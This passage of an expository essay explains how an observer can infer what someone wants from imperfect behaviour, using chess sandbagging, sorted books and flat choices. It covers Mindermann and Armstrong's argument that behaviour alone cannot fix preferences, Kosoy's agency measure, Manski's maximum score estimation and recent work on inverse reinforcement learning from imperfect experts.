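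*Detection of Everyday Errors*, a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, sorts the ways people notice their errors into three broad groups: they see something wrong with the action, they see something wrong with its result, or something prevents them from continuing. Errors of planning are harder to notice. Reason, in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, points out that they can go undetected for long periods and that people may still disagree about them afterwards. Failing to turn back is therefore weaker evidence of intention when the error may be in the plan.

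A slip may also reveal a goal that the person would prefer to hide. While discussing a colleague's talk, Norman meant to say "representation" but said "reputation". A follower of Freud might infer that he was worried about the speaker's reputation. Norman doesn't rule this out, but he notes that the words begin and end alike and are both nouns, which made the slip easy. One slip isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but if he kept making slips about people's reputations, even when the words sounded nothing alike, the hidden worry would become the better explanation.

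### Losing on purpose

A chess player may lose on purpose to lower his rating, so that he can enter a section for weaker players and win its prize. This is called sandbagging. Another player may lose because someone has paid him to. Both still want to win most of the time, so their goal is to win except when losing pays.

Such a player can lose a game with one bad move, and he plays soundly until then so that nobody notices. The disagreement set therefore contains only the few moves that throw games. He always follows the rival goal on those moves, so the majority rule gives the right answer, but only if the observer knows which moves to count. The player seems to be trying to win if all his moves are counted.

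The blunder rates that Anderson and colleagues measured can serve as a baseline for honest play. Suppose an amateur plays 40 games and faces five easy decisions in each, meaning positions where only 10% of the legal moves are blunders. Thirty of the games are in tournaments with prizes, and in the other ten only his rating is at stake. He blunders on 4 of the 200 easy decisions. An honest amateur would average one or two such blunders and would make at least four about one time in 16, so four blunders are not very suspicious.

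The observer then finds that all four blunders came in the ten games without prizes. If blunders were equally likely on every easy decision, the chance of this would be

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 1 / 281

The timing therefore provides about 8.1 bits of evidence that he throws games when only his rating is at stake. Even in those ten games, he made the right move in 46 of the 50 easy positions.

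The figure of 8.1 bits holds only if the observer had decided beforehand to compare games with and without prizes. If he had tried 100 ways of dividing the games and reported the most striking one, he would have to subtract 6.6 bits for that choice, leaving only 1.5. An innocent explanation is also possible, since the player may concentrate less when there is no prize. In that case he should also make more errors than usual in the harder positions of those games, whereas someone who throws games needs only one blunder in each.

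A careful cheat can wait for a hard position, where a blunder may provide only 1.4 bits of evidence against him. If he did this in all ten games, the total would be about 14 bits, but nobody could tell from his moves if he did it in only two or three.

A single fixed game is even harder to detect. Players blunder by accident in an easy position about once in 136 times, so one such blunder is at most 7.1 bits of evidence that the game was fixed. If one game in 10,000 is fixed, a game with such a blunder has only a little over a 1% chance of being fixed. Proof would have to come from outside the game, such as from a record of the payment.

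Sandbagging is easier to expose because the player eventually has to win. Suppose his rating has dropped to 1400 and he wins all five games of a prize tournament against opponents with the same rating. If we ignore draws, a player of 1400 strength does this 3.1% of the time and a player of 1800 strength does it 62% of the time, so the five wins are 4.3 bits of evidence that he is the stronger player. He may have improved or recovered from an illness, but neither would explain why he made easy blunders only when no prize was at stake.

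### Checking the errors that remain

The observer can use the same procedure for all three cases:

1. Find the goal that best explains the behaviour, together with the person's limits, such as a search budget, a slip rate or a level of skill.
2. Collect the errors that this explanation makes unlikely. A blunder in an easy position belongs on the list, while most blunders in hard positions don't.
3. Look for a short description of these errors, such as "always towards the office" or "only when there is no prize". Subtract the bits needed to state the description, and allow for the other descriptions that were tried.
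4. If a rival goal would explain the pattern, work out what that goal predicts elsewhere.
5. Observe the person again after changing something that should affect a limit and a goal differently.

The first step can go wrong if the observer has to infer both the goal and the limits from the same choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers several experts who share one goal but plan different distances ahead. Simple extensions of a standard method can wrongly assign several of them the same discount factor. Measuring the limits separately helps, as long as the task is of similar difficulty.

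The best change to make in the last step depends on the suspected cause.

| Change | If the cause is a short search | If the cause is a habit | If the cause is another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the consequences easier to see | Fewer errors | Little difference | The same choices |
| Point out the error | The person corrects it after some thought | The person corrects it immediately | The person defends it or does it again |
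| Remove whatever the other goal would gain | The same errors | The same errors | The errors stop |

Observing someone under a second set of conditions can provide information that repeated observation under the first would not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied people who choose by a version of the Boltzmann model that takes future rewards into account. They proved that many different rewards fit a person's behaviour in one environment, even if the observer knows that behaviour completely. If the observer also knows how the same person behaves in a sufficiently different environment, the rewards can be determined except for a constant added to all of them. The proof assumes that the goal stays the same and that the observer knows how much the person discounts the future.

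Without that knowledge, the procedure can't always distinguish a person who doesn't foresee a reward from one who doesn't care about it. A person may ignore the sign about the 30 coins because she wants coins now, or because she still can't picture having them later. In a related result, Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who knows someone's discount function and has a complete record of her behaviour may still be unable to work out what she would do with the same goal and a different discount function. This can happen with any two discount functions that differ within the length of the task, and it happens in nearly every environment if the two functions give the next step different weights. The observer therefore can't always calculate from a person's short-sighted choices what she would choose if she could see further, and may have to show her the later rewards and watch what she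 chooses.

The procedure also fails to detect a rival goal that calls for the same actions in every situation the observer can arrange, and a person who knows about the procedure can defeat it. A sandbagger who expects the observer to compare games with and without prizes can also deliberately lose some tournament games once he can no longer win a prize. His blunders will then be spread over both kinds of game, and his rating will fall even faster.

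## Can behaviour alone settle what someone wants?

A sandbagger can fool an observer who sees only some of what he does. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a person's behaviour would not settle what she wants even if the observer knew her whole policy, meaning every choice she would make in any situation.

A person can be described as a goal combined with a planner, a rule that takes any goal and returns a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and carelessness. The observer knows the policy and looks for a goal and a planner that together produce it.

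Behaviour alone can't settle what someone wants, because far too many pairs of a goal and a planner (a way of turning goals into actions) fit the same behaviour. Suppose the proposed goal for a chess player is to own as many teapots as possible. A planner that returns her way of playing chess whatever goal it receives will also return it for teapots, so the pair fits. Such a planner can be built for any policy and paired with any goal. Watching her in new situations can't help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows what she would do in them.

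This matters to anyone who wants to act on her behalf, because whatever they do, she might have a goal for which the result falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity doesn't remove the bad pairs

The teapot planner looks like cheating, and the obvious remedy is to prefer the pair with the shortest description. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this leaves several bad pairs in place:

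- She is indifferent to everything, and her planner returns her policy regardless.
- She has the contrived goal of doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She has the goal of avoiding exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- She has the opposite of her real goal, and her planner does with any goal what her real planner would do with its opposite.

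The last of these, the reversed pair, turns a player who wants to win and usually finds good moves into one who wants to lose and usually finds the moves that are worst for losing.

The argument about description length has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits her can get her policy by running the planner on the goal. The policy's description is therefore at most a few bits longer than the pair's.
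2. Anyone who has her policy can build the indifferent pair or either contrived pair from it with a few more lines of program.
3. Each of those pairs is therefore at most a few bits longer than the simplest pair that fits, whatever that is.
4. To get the reversed pair from the true one, put a minus sign in front of both the goal and the planner. The two signs cancel, so the policy stays the same and the description grows by only a few bits.

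If p is a planner and R a goal, −p is the planner for which −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R).

In the example of the 100 books, suppose that "keep the books printed before 1950" takes 20 bits to state. Listing the ten slips takes another 50.6 bits, so describing the true goal and a planner that makes those slips takes about 71 bits. Describing her sorting alone also takes about 71 bits, and describing each bad pair takes the same to within a few bits. A preference for short descriptions therefore doesn't help the observer choose between the pairs.

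"A few bits" depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the true pair is the single symbol 0 and the program for every other pair is enormously long. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that operations like adding a minus sign have short programs. Deciding which languages count as reasonable is an old open problem.

They also conjecture that for real people the true pair is much longer than the bad ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A believable account of someone's planner has to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Opinions about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and the order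 of questions can change how people assess their own values. A description of her biases would therefore include arbitrary choices by whoever judged them. The paper acknowledges that these arguments are mostly qualitative, but the case for the reversed pair doesn't depend on them.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a roughly rational choice.

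### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy proposed her agency measure partly to answer this argument. The measure takes how rare it is to serve a goal as well as the observed behaviour does, then subtracts the length of the goal's description. The table scores five goals for the sorted books, giving every possible sorting equal weight and allowing one bit for stating that the sorter has no preference.

| Goal | Books sorted as the goal requires | Bits for rarity | Bits to state the goal | Score |
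|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the books printed before 1950 | 90 | 55.9 | 20 | 35.9 |
| Keep the books printed in 1950 or later | 10 | 0.0 | 20 | −20.0 |
| Produce exactly her sorting | 100 | 100 | 70.6 | 29.4 |
| Put every book in the box she didn't choose | 0 | 0 | 70.6 | −70.6 |
| No preference | any sorting will do | 0 | 1 | −1.0 |

The reversed goal gets no points for rarity, because almost every sorting serves it at least as well as hers. The contrived goal scores fairly close to the true one only because the table gives all sortings equal weight. With Kosoy's own random draw, the contrived goal would score about zero. Even a sensible goal would then score high only if it were much harder to serve than to state.

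A commenter on Kosoy's early post doubted that the measure could exclude contrived goals, because a short wrapper around any policy's program turns it into a reward for following that policy, and the wrapper seemed to add very little length. Kosoy replied that the added length was very large by her standards, because the goal's length minus the policy's has to be "substantially negative", meaning that the goal must be much shorter than the policy. The commenter then pointed out that any way of shortening the reward would shorten the policy too, so the policy could never be much longer than the goal. Kosoy agreed that this was true of the contrived reward and said that this was why her measure rejects it. Other goals can be much shorter than the policies that serve them.

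The two sides also count different things. Mindermann and Armstrong add the length of the planner to the length of the goal, so every bias in the planner makes the true pair longer. Kosoy doesn't count the planner's length, so a long list of biases doesn't count against the true goal.

The disadvantage is that a regular bias can be mistaken for part of the goal. If people bid more when their social security numbers end in high digits, their bids fit the goal "get good value, but pay more if your number ends in high digits" better than "get good value" alone. The extra clause is short, so with enough bids the measure would probably count the bias as something they wanted.

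### An assumption about people

Kosoy's measure excludes the reversed pair by assuming that people serve their own goals better than haphazard behaviour would. The pair violates only that assumption, since its goal is short and its planner fits every choice the person would ever make.

No observation could favour the assumption over the reversed pair, because both lead to the same predictions. Asking her what she wants wouldn't help, because her answers are part of her policy, and someone who always makes the worst move for her goal would also give the worst answer for it. The assumption is therefore a choice, one of the normative assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong think an observer needs.

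It is sensible to assume that people tend to bring about what they want, because that tendency is part of what we mean by wanting something. But the assumption may be false of part of someone's life. A lonely man who wants friends may put people off so reliably that he would have more friends if he behaved at random. An observer who judged him only by his conversations would conclude that he wanted to be alone. Seeing him go out every evening to meet people might correct that impression.

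Other measures of goal-directedness don't have this assumption built in. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. It describes an agent by its goal and a device by how it responds to each input. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go, than a list of its weights. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. The paper's agent errs at an unknown rate, and the calculation averages over all rates from 0 to 1. With only two options, an error rate of 90% is as acceptable as one of 10%, so the woman's sorting has a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰·⁶ whether she wanted to keep the old books or the new ones. Limiting the error rate to less than one half, as the theorems about randomly wrong labels do, would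 break the tie.

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does, instead of comparing the goal with a device. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits per choice, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this can give a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random choice. Like Kosoy's measure, theirs gives less credit for easy tasks. When they enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, the best policy's score for reaching it fell. But computing the score requires running other policies in the same environment, so an observer can't do it from records alone.

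Kosoy has a more general argument for treating people as having goals. In her view, calling an AI system "aligned" or "safe" already presupposes that people have more or less definite values and choose according to them, because otherwise the system would have nothing to be aligned with. This is her reply to some critics of her programme, who object that people are too inconsistent to have utility functions. She compares a person's values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

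The argument is persuasive about the question it addresses. Someone who asks which AI system to choose already assumes that her choices can serve her values, which largely rules out the reversed pair. But an observer can't use the argument to work out which values she has, or which of her regular habits are mistakes. Kosoy doesn't expect philosophical argument to settle the matter, and wants to test the finished theory against intuition and cognitive science.

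### What Kosoy has not proved

Even with the reversed pair excluded, several goals may score equally well. In an early post, Kosoy conjectured that this stops mattering when the score is high enough, because if a policy scores high for two goals, each with its own prior beliefs, the best policy for one should be nearly the best for the other. She soon wrote that she thought the formal statement was false, although a different version might work.

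When a commenter objected that two different goals can always have the same best policy, she answered that she wanted to produce behaviour that serves the person's goal, perhaps with more computing power than the person has, and not necessarily to find the goal itself. For that purpose, the inferred goal can differ from the real one as long as both call for much the same actions.

In 2023 she proposed a conjecture for an easier case, in which the observer knows the person's prior and the person's policy is the best possible. If such a policy is perfect for two goals, the conjecture says, the goals must be locally equivalent. Around any course of events, one must equal the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant:

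U₁ = αU₂ + β, with α > 0

A reader asked whether a small change to the goal, far from anything the policy does, would leave the policy optimal. In the board game Go, for example, valuing some weird position at −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and gave a counterexample, in which a copy of the goal assigns the value 0 to everything that follows some action the policy never takes. Values run from 0 to 1, so the change can only make that action less attractive, and the policy remains optimal. But after that action, the original goal still distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and the copy doesn't, so no positive α can make them match.

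Another reader later constructed two goals that are not locally equivalent, even though the same very simple policy is best for both. He suspected that complex policies have the same problem but found it hard to construct an example. Kosoy thinks a repaired version of the conjecture might still be true.

If a perfect chess player never opens with a certain pawn, her goal could be "win" or "win, but treat any game with that opening as lost". Both goals lead to the same play, so confusing them does no harm. But an ordinary player might avoid the opening only because she misjudges it. An assistant that had inferred the second goal would then never tell her that the opening was good.

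Kosoy expects exact inference only as the agency score grows without limit, and at that point the person already acts perfectly, so nobody can help her do better. At any lower score, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. Suppose the woman puts 10% of books in the wrong box, and an assistant sorts her next books by the goal he has inferred. If the inferred goal is wrong about 12% of them, she would sort them more accurately herself. Kosoy suggests giving the assistant some other advantage, such as more information or faster computation, but has not proved that this would be enough.

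Random slips are an exception. The observer in the book example could work out the right rule from a woman who never got more than 90% right, because her slips did not favour any rival rule. Economists have proved a result of this kind that assumes very little about the errors.

### Maximum score estimation

Suppose a tenant compares flats two at a time, and would pay €5 more a month for each minute that a flat saves her on the way to work. An observer sees the rents, the journey times and her choices, and wants to know how much a minute is worth to her. In the standard model, she chooses the first flat if

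X·b + ε ≥ 0

where X lists the differences between the two flats, b gives the weight she puts on each difference, and ε is an error that the observer can't see. The method in Manski (1975), *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, is to try different weights, count how many of her choices each set predicts correctly, and keep the set with the highest count.

The method requires her errors to have a median of zero for every pair of flats, so that an error is as likely to favour one flat as the other. She then chooses her preferred flat more than half the time. Her errors can be large for some pairs and small for others, and their distribution can otherwise have any shape, so we don't need to know it exactly.

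Given enough choices among sufficiently varied flats, the observer recovers her weights up to multiplication by a positive number. Weights of 5 and 1 are equivalent to 10 and 2, because both make a minute worth €5. Here too, an assumption about the person excludes the reversed goal, since a negative multiplier would give weights that predict her choices wrongly more than half the time.

This is the majority rule again, but the observer learns more slowly than with the books. Suppose he has a candidate value per minute that is wrong by a small amount δ. It disagrees with the true value only on pairs of flats that she likes almost equally, and the share of such pairs is roughly proportional to δ. On those pairs she picks the better flat only slightly more than half the time, and this margin is also roughly proportional to δ. After n choices, the true value therefore leads by about nδ² correct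 predictions, while chance moves the count by about √(nδ). The lead exceeds the chance variation only when

nδ² > √(nδ), or δ > 1/n^(1/3)

The error is therefore inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of choices. To make the estimate ten times as precise, the observer needs a thousand times as many choices, whereas most statistical estimates would need a hundred times as many.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, found conditions under which a smoother way of scoring reaches the usual speed. The chance of choosing one flat over another must depend only on the difference in their overall value. The flats must also meet a stricter condition, that among pairs with the same difference in overall value, the average of any other combination of their features is proportional to that difference. One of the permitted scores is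 equivalent to fitting a Boltzmann model, so under these conditions that model recovers the right relative weights even if the errors don't follow its formula.

The errors don't have to be independent either. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) proves that the estimates still approach the true weights when choices share hidden influences, as they might if the same people choose among the same products.

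Regular mistakes, however, can mislead the observer. If the tenant always underestimates how long bus journeys take, her errors for flats on bus routes no longer have a median of zero, so the observer will conclude that she likes buses.

### Errors and hidden reasons in economics

Most economic models assume more than this. In the one that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe, each action has a value Q that the observer tries to infer, plus a random shock that only the chooser knows about. She picks the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of action a in situation s is

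exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

where the sum runs over all the available actions and σ sets the size of the shocks. This is the Boltzmann model, but nobody in it makes a mistake. A tenant who takes the apparently worse flat may have misread the advertisement, or she may have liked the view. An observer who knows nothing about the view can't tell which.

Even an observer who knows these probabilities exactly can work out only the differences between the values of actions. With ten situations and three actions in each, the observer has 20 independent numbers but needs to find 30 rewards. Economists often supply the missing numbers by assuming a reward for one action in every situation, for instance that doing nothing is worth zero. If the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly, but it may wrongly predict what people would do in new conditions. Without such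 an assumption, the observer can use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward, which is another contrived goal that always fits.

Researchers can also assume the goal and infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game. This let them infer what the servers believed about their chances with different serves.

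### Learning from imperfect experts

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume a form of the Boltzmann model, with a known level of randomness and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Their observer chooses which environments to watch the expert in, and starts by trying each in turn. After that period, the observer's worst error across the environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so randomness of the assumed kind averages out.

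If the expert falls short of the behaviour the model assumes, the guarantees still hold, but with an additional error proportional to the shortfall. More demonstrations don't remove that error.

In a test with 100 simulated mazes, a version that skipped the initial period did as well with 20 demonstrations as an observer who took the mazes in rotation did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls blocked every goal, the expert wandered evenly over the squares she could reach, which showed that she had no preference among those squares.

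In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume no pattern of errors but require the observer to state a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. The observer then keeps every reward under which all the people stay within their limits and rejects the rest.

If the declared limits are correct, adding demonstrators can only narrow the set of possible reward functions. Suppose earlier demonstrators have tried 20 combinations of situation and action, and a new one spends 40% of her time on other combinations. If each reward function's values add up to 1 and her declared limit is below 0.4/20, or 0.02, her record will exclude some reward functions that fit all the earlier records.

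The remaining rewards are nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to the best and the limits on their shortfalls are small. They can also be nearly right when everyone is far from the best, but only if the demonstrators between them expose every seriously wrong reward and their limits are close to their actual shortfalls. If someone falls short by 0.30 and her limit is 0.30, any reward that would put her shortfall at 0.31 is ruled out.

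Kim and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators can both stay wrong by a fixed amount in cases where their own error bound is arbitrarily small. Methods that look for the most probable reward tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including frequent mistakes. The declared limits avoid this because they allow a frequent action to be a mistake.

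But the observer has to get the limits from something other than the behaviour. If he sets everyone's limit to 1, every reward passes, including the reverse of the true one. If he sets a limit too low, he may exclude the true reward. A reward that values everything equally passes whatever the limits are, so the researchers had to add further rules to avoid choosing it.
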